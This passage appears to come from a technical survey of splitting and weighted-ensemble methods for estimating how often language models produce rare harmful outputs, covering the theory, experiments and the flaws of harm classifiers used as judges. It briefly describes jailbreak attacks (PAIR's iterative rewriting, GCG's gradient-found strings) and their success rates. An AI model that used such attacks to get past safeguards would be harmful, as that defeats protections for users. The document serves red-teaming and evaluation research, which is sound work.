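Suppose four responses have highest scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The algorithm drops the response that reached only 0.1 and multiplies the estimate by 3/4. It then picks one of the remaining responses, say the one that reached 0.4, which first scored above 0.1 at token 12. It copies the first 12 tokens of that response and generates a new ending. The new response's highest score is therefore above 0.1, but it may be above or below 0.4.

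The branch has to start where the survivor first crossed the level. At that point we know only that the response has passed it, so a fresh continuation is a correct draw. Branching from the survivor's highest-scoring checkpoint would use knowledge of how the survivor turned out, and the new responses would score too highly.

López and Azarbahram use a simpler version with fixed levels, drawing each new population from the states saved at the level crossings. The adaptive version doesn't need levels set in advance. The theorem that Bréhier and Lelièvre cite covers this version, including cases with ties.

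Applying this scheme to language models creates some difficulties. If the score jumps only when the response is complete, the copy has no tokens left to rewrite and is an exact duplicate. Graphics processors work fastest on large batches, so in practice the algorithm would drop perhaps a tenth of the population at once instead of one response at a time. If a separate judge defines the event, a response could be harmful even though its scores stayed low. The algorithm would have to count each such response when it dropped it, with a weight equal to the running estimate divided by N.

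### The weighted ensemble

Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced the weighted ensemble in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their version compares prefixes at the same checkpoint and gives each one a weight.

1. Start N empty prefixes, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Have the original model extend every prefix to the next checkpoint, leaving the weights unchanged.
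3. Use the guide to sort the prefixes into groups, called bins.
4. Decide how many prefixes each occupied bin should have, with at least one per bin and N in all. Fill each bin by drawing from its current members with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
5. Share the bin's total weight equally among its new members, and return to step 2.
6. When the responses are complete, skip the sorting and add up the weights of those in the event.

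Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of prefixes. A bin with few prefixes therefore gains copies with small weights, while a crowded bin loses some prefixes and the remaining ones carry larger weights.

Adaptive splitting removes responses below the level, but the weighted ensemble keeps at least one prefix in every occupied bin. Keeping these prefixes gives some protection against a poor guide, because a prefix that looks harmless can still lead to the event and be counted. However, it may carry a large weight, and counting it can then raise the estimate far above the true probability.

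### Why any grouping gives an unbiased estimate

Let wᵢ be the weight of prefix i and ψᵢ its value, and consider the total

S = Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ.

At the start, every prefix is empty and has value p, so S = p. When the model extends a prefix, the prefix's weight stays the same and its value stays the same on average, so the average of S does not change.

Resampling also leaves the average of S unchanged. Let bin b have total weight W_b and receive n_b new members. Each one is a copy of prefix i with probability wᵢ/W_b and gets a weight of W_b/n_b. The bin's expected contribution afterwards is

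n_b × (W_b/n_b) × Σᵢ (wᵢ/W_b)ψᵢ = Σᵢ wᵢψᵢ,

where the sums run over the bin's old members. This is what the bin contributed before.

At the end, each value is 1 or 0, so S is the total weight of the responses in the event, which is the estimate. The estimate therefore averages p for any number of prefixes. The size and boundaries of the bins cancel out of the calculation. The estimate stays unbiased even if we sort the prefixes at random, change the guide halfway through or choose the bins after looking at the current prefixes, as long as these choices don't depend on tokens the model has yet to write.

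### What determines the variance

The choice of bins does affect the variance. Liu and colleagues derive an exact formula, which adds up two contributions at each checkpoint and averages them over runs:

Σᵢ wᵢ²Uᵢ + Σ_b (W_b²/n_b)V_b.

Uᵢ is the variance of prefix i's value after the model extends it to the next checkpoint. It measures how much the next tokens could change the chance of reaching the event. V_b is the variance of the values within bin b, so it is zero if all the prefixes in the bin are equally likely to end in the event. A useful guide therefore only has to group prefixes with similar values, not estimate those values.

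For a large population and fixed bins, each checkpoint at which the algorithm resamples contributes about

(1/N) × Σ_b π_b²H_b/α_b,

where π_b is the probability that an ordinary prefix falls in bin b, α_b is the share of the population that the bin receives, and H_b is the variance, among prefixes that start in the bin, of their value at the next checkpoint. The first stretch of text, before any resampling, adds its own variance divided by N.

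The best allocation makes α_b proportional to π_b√H_b, so a rare bin should get many continuations only if their outcomes are uncertain enough. Nobody knows H_b in advance, so Liu and colleagues use equal shares, which can waste samples when there are many bins. With equal shares, doubling the number of bins reduces the variance only if it cuts the sum of π_b²H_b by more than half.

### An example with two groups

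Suppose that after the first few tokens, one prefix in 100 is risky and ends in harm 1% of the time. The other 99 end in harm once in a million times. The overall probability is

p = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴.

With 1,000 direct responses, the variance is p(1 − p)/1,000, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷. The relative error is about 315%, and roughly 90% of such experiments would produce no harmful response.

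If we generate 1,000 prefixes, about ten will be risky. If a guide separates the two groups perfectly, we can resample so that each group has 500 prefixes, then finish all 1,000 responses. The model writes the same number of tokens as before, apart from differences in response length. A harmful response from the risky group now adds 0.01/500 = 0.00002 to the estimate.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Variance |
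|---|---|---|
| How many of the first 1,000 prefixes are risky | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01² / 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Endings in the risky group | 0.01² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Endings in the ordinary group | 0.99² × 0.000001 / 500 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total variance is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, 20 times lower than for direct sampling, and the relative error falls from 315% to about 70%. The equal split is close to optimal here because π√H is nearly the same for both groups.

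The ordinary group produces only 1% of the harm but 40% of the variance. A harmful response from that group would add 0.99/500, or about 0.002, to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability. This would happen in one run in 2,000, so someone who repeated the experiment 40 times would have a 98% chance of never seeing it, and would then underestimate the variance by about 40%.

A poor guide would lose the whole advantage. Suppose the guide puts a random 1% of prefixes in the small group and the rest in the large one. Each group still gets 500 continuations, but the large group now produces 99% of the harm, and each harmful response in it has almost twice the weight it would have under direct sampling. The variance is therefore about twice that of direct sampling. The prefixes must also differ in their chance of ending in harm. If every prefix had the same one in 10,000 chance, no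 guide could reduce the variance.

### Toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested the weighted ensemble on TinyStories-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The model continued each of four openings for 20 tokens, and a toxicity classifier called ToxiGuardrail scored the text. The rare event was a final score above a threshold set separately for each opening.

Liu and colleagues ran splitting 40 times, each time with 14,336 prefixes and resampling every four tokens. They estimated the reference probabilities from 1,048,576 direct samples. They compared splitting with two methods that first train a new sampling distribution: twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer generation token by token, and LMTailRisk, the importance sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Each of these also used 14,336 samples in total, 10,240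 for training and 4,096 for the estimate.

Liu and colleagues used the classifier's score for the unfinished story as one guide. They made the bins narrower at higher scores, with boundaries at the median, the 75th percentile, the 87.5th percentile and so on, and at some fixed scores near the threshold.

An early score can be misleading, since a story that will turn toxic may still look innocent. In one run, a story about a stubborn donkey scored −1.2 after four tokens and −4.1 after eight. Its score then rose to 0.7 and 6.3 and finished at 9.3, above the threshold of 7. Sorting by score would have treated its prefix as less promising after eight tokens than after four.

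The other guides therefore begin with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes inside each layer. Liu and colleagues reduced each prefix's hidden state to 32 numbers, then sorted the prefixes into 12 groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. After the eighth or twelfth token, the algorithm switched to the classifier's score. This requires access to the language model's internal computations but no training of the model.

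The table shows the results for an opening in which a girl finds a huge old cabinet. The reference probability is 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Efficiency is the variance of direct sampling divided by the variance of the method, for the same number of responses. The row for direct sampling is calculated from the reference probability.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs returning zero | Efficiency |
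|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, last-layer hidden states, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
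| Weighted ensemble, hidden states of layers 3 and 4, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |

Liu and colleagues report the efficiencies for the weighted ensemble. Applying the same formula to the full budget of 14,336 samples gives the efficiencies for the two trained methods.

With the score alone, 97% of the final responses were toxic, yet the method was less efficient than direct sampling, which would produce about one toxic response in 80,000. Finding many examples of an event doesn't guarantee a precise estimate of its probability, because the examples may descend from a few prefixes, and an occasional example with a large weight can outweigh thousands of others.

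Using hidden states followed by the score improved modestly on direct sampling, by a factor of about two. The typical error of one run was still about 160% of the true probability, and reducing it to 10% would take about 3.7 million responses, compared with 8 million for direct sampling. The method's more visible advantage is that it almost always returns a positive estimate, while direct sampling with this budget usually returns zero.

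### How reliable are the comparisons?

The averages in the table are too uncertain to rank the methods by their closeness to the reference. The reference comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million samples, so its relative error is about 28%. The average of the 40 runs with last-layer hidden states has an error of about 25%. Liu and colleagues report that the best average was only 1% from the reference, but with errors this large, such close agreement must be partly luck.

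Across 32 combinations of hidden states and switching points, the averages on this opening ranged from 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.0 × 10⁻⁵, and 21 were below the reference. An unbiased estimator can produce this pattern if most runs are somewhat low and a few are far too high. The combinations in the main comparison are among those closest to the reference, but an investigator could not have identified them without knowing the reference value.

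Estimates can vary little between runs and still be far off, as they were for the opening "Once upon a time, there was a". The reference probability was 2.19 × 10⁻⁵. The 40 runs that used only the score varied so little that the calculated efficiency was 23.6, but their average was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is 88% too low. The estimator is unbiased, so these runs must have missed rare outcomes in which the estimate is very large. The two-group example had the same problem on a smaller scale. With hidden states from the last layer, the average was 10% too low and the efficiency was 2.5.

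The gain was even smaller on an opening that breaks off in the middle of "rhinoceros", where the same guide had an efficiency of about 1.02, calculated from the spread of its 40 estimates.

Changes to the settings also had large effects. On "Once upon a time, there was a", the average was off by 36% with four bins, 10% with 12, 91% with 16 and 94% with 24. Liu and colleagues connect the larger errors with 16 and 24 bins to the theory, since extra bins spread the same population more thinly. Resampling every two tokens gave an error of 67%, compared with 10% for every four tokens and 14% for every five. They suggest two tokens add too little information for the hidden states to separate the prefixes.

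The effect of population size is harder to explain. Reducing the population from 14,336 to 12,048 should raise the variance by only about a fifth, but the error rose from 10% to 96% and the share of runs returning zero rose from 18% to 57.5%. Changes this large suggest that the good result at the standard setting depends partly on the particular clusters or runs. Liu and colleagues had chosen the guide for that setting because its average was closest to the reference.

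They also try to measure the quality of a guide from the runs themselves. They estimate a prefix's value by adding up the final weights of its descendants that reach the event and dividing by the prefix's own weight. The spread of these estimates within each bin then gives the bin's contribution to the variance. By this measure, the hidden-state guides did better than the score at most checkpoints. But random bins, the worst guide, looked best because almost none of their runs reached the event, so they appeared to contribute no variance.

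### Jailbreaks on larger models

Liu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests in six categories. They selected one request per category for each model. The event was a response of up to 256 tokens that scored above a threshold, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark's evaluator, a model with about two billion parameters, assigned the scores.

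Each run used 1,024 prefixes and resampled them every 16 tokens. The guide was the last layer's hidden states up to token 96 and the evaluator's score after that. Each request had five runs, and the reference probabilities came from 10,000 direct samples. The trained methods used 768 samples for training and 256 for the estimate.

The weighted ensemble with hidden states and the score had the most accurate average on each of the 12 requests, with errors between 6.5% and 35%. On a request about over-the-counter drugs, for example, it was off by 26%, compared with 61% for the score alone and 129% for LMTailRisk. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful response to that request in any of its five runs. The weighted ensemble was also faster on a single graphics card, taking 90 minutes for Llama, compared with 109 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 176 for LMTailRisk.

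These events are common enough for direct sampling to measure easily. For three of the Llama requests, the table compares the splitting results with what direct sampling would achieve with the same number of responses, 1,024. The figures after ± are standard deviations, and those for direct sampling are calculated from the reference.

| Category of request | Direct sampling | Weighted ensemble | Share of its final responses in the event |
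|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% ± 0.50% | 2.23% ± 0.52% | 2.90% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% ± 0.60% | 3.19% ± 0.76% | 2.33% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% ± 0.16% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 0.61% |

For the two more common events, the weighted ensemble's estimates varied at least as much as those from direct sampling, and for hate and harassment it found fewer harmful responses than direct sampling would. For illegal goods, the spread suggests an efficiency of about five, but five runs give only a rough measure of spread, and the true figure could be below one.

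For disinformation, each run contained about 30 harmful responses, but their weights were so unequal that they were worth only about six equally weighted ones. Direct sampling would have produced about 27, all with the same weight. The experiment therefore shows that the weighted ensemble can beat methods that use most of a small budget on training, but not that it has an advantage over direct sampling for large models. Showing that would require a test on much rarer events.

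### Using the same responses for a new event

The definition of harm often changes after an experiment. A developer might lower a classifier's threshold or add a new kind of misuse. The developer can reuse the weighted ensemble's responses because their text came from the original model and their weights do not depend on how the final judge rates them. The developer only has to rate the stored responses again and add up the weights of those that meet the new definition. The proof of unbiasedness still applies, since the old guide is just another way of forming bins.

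Importance sampling can also reuse its samples when the definition of the event changes, provided that the distribution it samples from still produces every kind of response in the new event. But a distribution trained for the old event may rarely or never produce responses outside it. The ideal distribution for the old event never does, so reweighting its samples cannot recover the responses that the new definition adds.

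Liu and colleagues put a lower bound on this problem. Let ρ be the fraction of the new event's probability that the old definition left out, and let η be the probability that the trained distribution produces a response in that part. With N samples, the relative variance is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N.

One experiment tested reuse on the "rhinoceros" opening by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. About 85% of the new probability therefore came from outputs that did not meet the old threshold. If a trained distribution produced such outputs only once in 1,000 samples, the relative error with 4,096 samples would be at least 42%.

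In the experiment, the error of the average rose from 7.5% to 61% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and from 3% to 58% for LMTailRisk. The weighted ensemble with last-layer hidden states stayed within 4% at every threshold.

This change favoured the weighted ensemble, because a guide that steers sampling towards very toxic stories also produces moderately toxic ones. For an unrelated event, such as a story that reveals private information, the ensemble's estimate would remain unbiased but could be less precise than one from direct sampling. Direct samples can also be reused for any event, and they have no weights that could reduce precision.

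### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

Greedy decoding removes the randomness this method needs, so every prefix value would be 0 or 1 from the start. If another model wrote the prompts with random sampling, the algorithm could still split along the tokens of the prompt, but not after the target began its reply. Low temperatures cause a milder version of the problem because they make likely tokens even likelier, so many copies will repeat one another.

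Many systems sample randomly but first remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps just enough of them to cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 95%. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. These rescaled probabilities still depend only on the prompt and the prefix, so the weighted ensemble works as before, and its estimate applies to the truncated distribution.

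The sampling settings must match those in deployment, because rare events often depend on unlikely tokens. If every harmful response contains a token that truncation removes, the probability of a harmful response under truncation is zero, however common such responses are in ordinary sampling. Correcting for different settings afterwards is rarely practical. If truncation removed 5% of the probability at every step, only about two in a million untruncated responses of 256 tokens would be possible under truncation.

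### The cost of copying and scoring

Copying a prefix's text takes almost no computation, but a transformer also keeps a cache of intermediate results (keys and values) for every token it has read. Without the cache, the model has to read the whole prefix again. With a checkpoint every 16 tokens, as in the jailbreak experiments, it would reread 1,920 tokens per response to write 256. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process many tokens in parallel, but the number of reread tokens grows with the square of the response's length if the checkpoints stay equally far apart.

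Keeping the caches takes memory instead. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 128 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, so 1,024 responses of 256 tokens would need about 32 gigabytes. The GPU that Liu and colleagues used has 24 gigabytes, and the model takes up much of that. Software can save space by storing the cache of a shared prefix only once.

In *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues reorder the caches in memory when copying prefixes, so the model never rereads a prefix. Their method samples solutions to mathematics problems rather than estimating rare events, but it copies and drops prefixes in a similar way. At the same budget, 95% of problems finished within 74 seconds, compared with 1,318 seconds for a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Much of the difference probably comes from running many particles in parallel, which a single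 chain cannot do.

The efficiency figures include only the number of responses, not the computation used to score them. Direct sampling rates each response once. In the jailbreak experiments, a guide that used the score throughout would need 16 ratings per response, and the version that started with hidden states would need about ten. This matters little when the judge is much smaller than the model under test. If the judge were another large model, the ratings could take more computation than the responses, and a twofold gain in efficiency would not make up for the extra ratings.

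## Can a harm classifier serve as the score?

In splitting, a harm classifier can guide the sampler, by determining which prefixes or responses the algorithm copies, and it can define the event, by determining which finished responses count as harmful. Liu and colleagues used one classifier for both. A classifier that guides the sampler badly usually wastes samples, but if it defines the event badly, the algorithm estimates the probability of the wrong event.

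### Mistakes in guiding the sampler

In splitting along generation, a poor score leaves the estimate unbiased but wastes samples, which can look like bias. In *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) simulated a particle moving between two low-energy regions by either of two routes. The probability of this event was between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁹. They tried three scores: the distance from the start, the closeness to the destination and the horizontal position. With too few runs, the confidence intervals for the three scores did not overlap, so the estimates looked biased. The intervals overlapped with more runs, but in a rarer case even six million runs were not enough.

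Errors in the guide matter more in static splitting because it discards everything below each level. If a second judge defines the event, the algorithm loses any harmful response that the guide rates low. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (2023) shows this effect on a problem whose score takes a lot of computation. When splitting used only a less compute-intensive approximation of that score, its estimate was well below the true probability.

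The algorithm can avoid this loss by counting harmful particles as it drops them, as adaptive splitting on trajectories does. This removes the bias in principle. But if harmful responses that the guide rates low occur once in a million, a population of 1,000 will rarely contain one. Most runs would then miss them, and an occasional run would give a far too high estimate.

### Ratings of unfinished text

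The ideal score for an unfinished response is its prefix value, which *ProbGuard* (2026) uses as its measure of risk. An ordinary harm classifier instead rates the text so far as if it were complete. It should therefore give a low rating to a polite opening that usually leads to instructions for a crime, even though the opening's prefix value is high.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that a detector trained on whole responses performed clearly worse on partial ones. A monitor trained for partial text performed about as well as detectors that read the whole response. This monitor detected about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

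These figures may overstate how well such a monitor would guide splitting. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. If the prompt is fixed, such a classifier gives every prefix about the same rating, so it can't guide splitting. If splitting searches over prompts instead, the classifier would steer it towards prompts that sound dangerous, even when the model answers them safely.

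Classifiers can also react to words instead of meaning. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared where classifiers stopped 300 responses with where human annotators marked the first unsafe token. Two strong classifiers trained on token-level labels tended to stop responses before any unsafe content appeared, which the paper describes as consistent with keyword triggering. A guide should react early, but only to text that makes harm more likely. If the word "explosive" raises the rating equally in a safety lecture and in instructions, the algorithm will copy the lecture as often as the instructions.

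*HaloGuard 2.0* trains its English classifier on 584,575 responses, with each unsafe one labelled token by token from the point where the harm begins. This should make the classifier base its score on the answer, but it still learns to recognise harm only after it has started. In the toxic-story experiments, the model's hidden states were a better guide for the early tokens than the classifier's score.

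### Saturated and coarse ratings

Many classifiers output a probability of harm, and most of these probabilities lie very close to 0 or 1. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), spreads them out. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 differ by less than 0.001, but their logits are −6.9 and −11.5.

Converting a classifier's probabilities to logits doesn't change the order of the responses, so it doesn't change which ones an adaptive algorithm keeps. Using the classifier's original logits helps when rounding would create ties between probabilities. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. A service that reports three decimal places rounds every probability below 0.0005 to 0. Logits computed from these rounded probabilities have the same ties.

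Rounding ratings near 0 does more damage than rounding ratings near 1. If the event is a rating above 0.8, responses rated near 1 are already in the event, but the early levels have to separate responses rated near 0. Logits also matter for methods that use the size of the score, such as the tilted distributions of Dorman and colleagues.

A judge that gives grades from 1 to 5 produces ties no matter how the grades are stored. If the program counts these ties correctly, they only make it less efficient. When Bréhier and colleagues tested a program that ignored ties, its average estimate was about 1/86 of the true value for an event with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and about half the true value for one with a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

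### Judges that change their verdicts

Language model judges can give different verdicts on the same text. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The share of verdicts that flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. For the main judge it was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the inputs where its verdict ever changed. The judges chose the better of two answers, so these figures only roughly indicate how a harm judge would behave.

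When a noisy judge guides splitting along generation, the noise only makes the grouping less accurate. When static splitting rejects a move, it has to keep the particle's old rating, just as it keeps a randomly sampled response. Even then, it will reject most moves from a particle that got a high rating by luck, because similar texts rarely get equally lucky ratings.

Noise in the definition changes the probability being estimated. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, show that direct sampling, subset simulation and importance sampling all converge to the probability of a noisy failure, which is generally higher than the true one. Suppose that the noise-free scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is d above the mean. Noise with standard deviation τ changes the probability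 of passing the threshold from

Φ(−d/σ) to Φ(−d/√(σ² + τ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If τ is half of σ, a probability of one in 100 less than doubles, but a probability of one in a million rises about elevenfold. Far more responses lie just below a high threshold than above it, so noise lifts many over and drops few.

Taking more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated probability. Averaging ten ratings per response would reduce the elevenfold error to about 33% in this example, but would require ten times as many ratings. Pires and colleagues think repeated evaluation takes too many evaluations when probabilities are small, so they instead fit a smooth statistical model to the noisy scores.

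Whether the noise is an error depends on what is being estimated. *Reliability analysis for non-deterministic limit-states using stochastic emulators* (2024) treats the random draw in each evaluation as part of the outcome. This is right for estimating how often a deployed monitor will raise an alarm, since the monitor's randomness affects its alarms. But the harm in a response does not depend on the judge's random draw, so this approach is wrong for estimating how often the model causes harm.

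### False positives in the tail

Even a judge that never changes its mind makes mistakes. Let θ be the true rate of harm, r the classifier's recall (the share of harmful responses it flags) and f its false positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags). The classifier flags a fraction

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

of all responses. Take a true rate of one in a million, a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Out of a billion responses, 1,000 are harmful and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The flagged event is therefore about 11 times as frequent as real harm, and only about 8% of the flagged responses are harmful.

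The table keeps the same classifier and changes the true rate.

| True rate of harm | Rate of flagged responses | Flagged rate divided by true rate | Share of flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.90 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.09% |

When real harm is much rarer than false positives, the estimate mostly measures the classifier's false positive rate. If a developer reduced the true rate of harm from one in a million to one in ten million, the flagged rate would fall by only 7%.

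*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where language models label daily samples of what users see. It concludes that for rare violations the false positive rate matters more than recall, because the relative error from false positives is about f/θ and has no upper limit, while missed cases can lower the measured rate by at most 100%. Even within that limit, a recall of 1% would make an estimate 100 times too low.

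A false positive rate of one in 100,000 may be optimistic. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges equivalent wordings of the same safety policy. On unambiguous cases, rewording increased verdict flips by 2.7% to 6.5%, excluding replies that the researchers' program could not read. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge labelled the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe when the policy began with an irrelevant exception.

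### Why climbing the score collects errors

Splitting with perfect moves draws from the flagged responses in their natural proportions, so it does not increase the share of false positives. In the one-in-a-million example, about 92% of the final particles would be harmless, and direct sampling would eventually find the same share. But splitting reaches parts of the distribution where nobody has tested the classifier. Someone who sees final ratings above 0.99 might assume the responses are clear failures when most are harmless.

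These false positives vary with the model. A well-trained model rarely helps with a crime, but it often discusses crime legitimately. *HaloGuard 2.0* notes that responses about weapons, malware, self-harm, drugs and extremism are frequently legitimate. A score that rises with the vocabulary of these subjects steers the sampler towards history lessons and safety warnings. It could also produce text unlike anything in any classifier's training data, much as the readability index of Dorman and colleagues produced repeated syllables.

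Raising the final threshold helps only if harmful responses tend to score higher than false positives. If a strange string of characters scores highest, a stricter threshold increases the share of false positives. Imperfect moves can increase it further, because a family of false positives that is easy to vary may spread through the population while most changes to harmful responses are rejected.

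### Second judges and human labels

Splitting at least supplies plenty of flagged responses to check. A second judge can rate them again. Suppose that it recognises 90% of the harmful responses and repeats only 1% of the first judge's false positives. In the one-in-a-million example, the rate of responses flagged by both judges is

0.81 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.10 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.91 × 10⁻⁶,

and 89% of them are harmful. If the second judge repeats half of the false positives, the rate is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and only 14% are harmful. The second judge's accuracy on ordinary text matters less than whether it makes different mistakes from the first. It should also play no part in guiding the sampler, so that the algorithm does not select responses for their ability to fool it.

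With the weighted ensemble, a second judge can rate all the stored responses after the run, including the unflagged ones, and may find harm that the first judge missed.

Human reviewers can estimate the precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The true rate is then

θ = m × precision / recall.

In the example, this is 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0826/0.9, or one in a million. Labelling 200 independent flagged responses would yield about 17 harmful ones and a relative error of 24% in the estimated precision. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 1,100 labels. However, final particles are rarely independent. If all 200 descend from five ancestors, the labels may carry little more information than five independent cases. For a weighted ensemble, reviewers should draw responses in proportion to their weights, or the many low-weight responses will dominate the labels.

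The reviewers must label responses from the distribution being measured. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.999%, and using that figure in the formula would give an estimate 12 times too high. Dobi and colleagues take their validation cases from the same random sample as their main estimate because the classifier's error rates may differ between ordinary cases and those that carry the most weight. They also send the most influential flagged cases to experts before accepting a sudden rise as real. The experts usually find borderline material rather than innocent content, so a false positive may still deserve attention.

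A common alternative is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language model judges. It solves the formula for m to get

θ = (m − f)/(r − f).

This works well when real harm is common, but when harm is rare it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, m is 10.9 in a million and f is 10 in a million. If f is uncertain by 10%, the difference is 0.9 ± 1.0 in a million, which is compatible with no harm. Labelling flagged responses avoids the subtraction.

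Neither correction can recover the harm a judge misses if it flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero or less, whatever the judge's recall.

### A test on stored jailbreaks

*SCARCE* combines static splitting with a correction of this kind. It replaces the classifier's rating with a score computed from the hidden states of the classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which is trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. To compute the score, the method averages the last hidden layer over the text, compresses the resulting 4,096 numbers to 64, and measures how far the result lies along one direction. The best direction was the one in which the data varied most.

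In the experiment, a response counts as a jailbreak if Llama Guard gives it a probability of being unsafe above 0.80. Splitting instead estimates the probability of a high position along the chosen direction, and the method multiplies this by precision divided by recall to get the jailbreak rate. A distance measure that had worked well as the score on images of digits had an average error of 57% here, compared with 2.6% for the simple direction. The distance measure magnified noise in the many dimensions that carried almost no information.

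In the experiment, a fraction η of a hypothetical population of users are attackers. They attack Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request after seeing the target's replies. The 2.6% is an average over five turns of the attack and values of η from one in 1,000 to one in ten. On average, the bootstrap intervals for the reference probabilities extend about 28% on either side.

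The experiment appears to resample stored data rather than search for new jailbreaks. It uses 40,320 records, from 2,016 requests with 20 turns each. *SCARCE* describes no moves that change a prompt or response, and refers to a "constructed latent fleet". Populations ranged from 20,000 to 500,000 particles, and a typical run took 0.3 seconds, far too little time for an eight-billion-parameter model to write thousands of responses.

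The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference is the jailbreak rate in the same records, multiplied by η. If the 28% intervals are 95% confidence intervals, the references have a typical error of about 14%, and even a perfect estimate from separate data would differ from them by about 11% on average. The 2.6% error is a useful check that the program can recover a proportion from a data set, but it doesn't show that Markov chain moves can find rare jailbreaks in text.

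The jailbreaks themselves were not rare either. PAIR succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and the small probabilities come from multiplying by an assumed η. Directly sampling 300 to 1,900 attacks would measure these success rates with a relative standard error of 10%. The formula also treats harm from ordinary users as negligible. With one attacker per 1,000 users and a success rate of 5%, attackers cause five flagged responses per 100,000. A false positive rate of one in 100,000 among ordinary users would add another 20%. With one attacker per 10,000 users, the same false positive rate would triple the total.

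*SCARCE* gives a formula for the corresponding error in its own score. If P_b and P_h are the fractions of benign and harmful cases above the threshold, the relative error is

[(1 − η)/η] × P_b/P_h.

When η is one in 1,000, a benign fraction a thousandth as large as the harmful one doubles the estimate. The paper therefore recommends choosing scores by how well they keep benign cases away from the harmful region, rather than how well they separate the two groups on average. Across the six kinds of score it compared, a measure of this one-sided overlap matched the ranking of errors much better than symmetric measures did.

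A second test used attacks in the style of GCG, which uses gradients to find strings that break a model's safeguards. With the precision and recall from the PAIR data, the estimate was 0.58 times the target. After the researchers measured both again on the new attacks, it was 1.03 times the target, so the direction and threshold transferred but the correction had to be recalculated. In both tests, Llama Guard also supplied the labels that determine precision and recall. The correction therefore recovers the rate at which Llama Guard would flag responses, including its false positives, and converting that to a rate of harm would still require human labels.

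### A bound on overestimates

*SCARCE* also proves a bound that holds even if the investigator stops a run early. Let P be the true probability of reaching the current level. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate of P stays below P/δ throughout the run. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the estimate is less than 20 times the true value.

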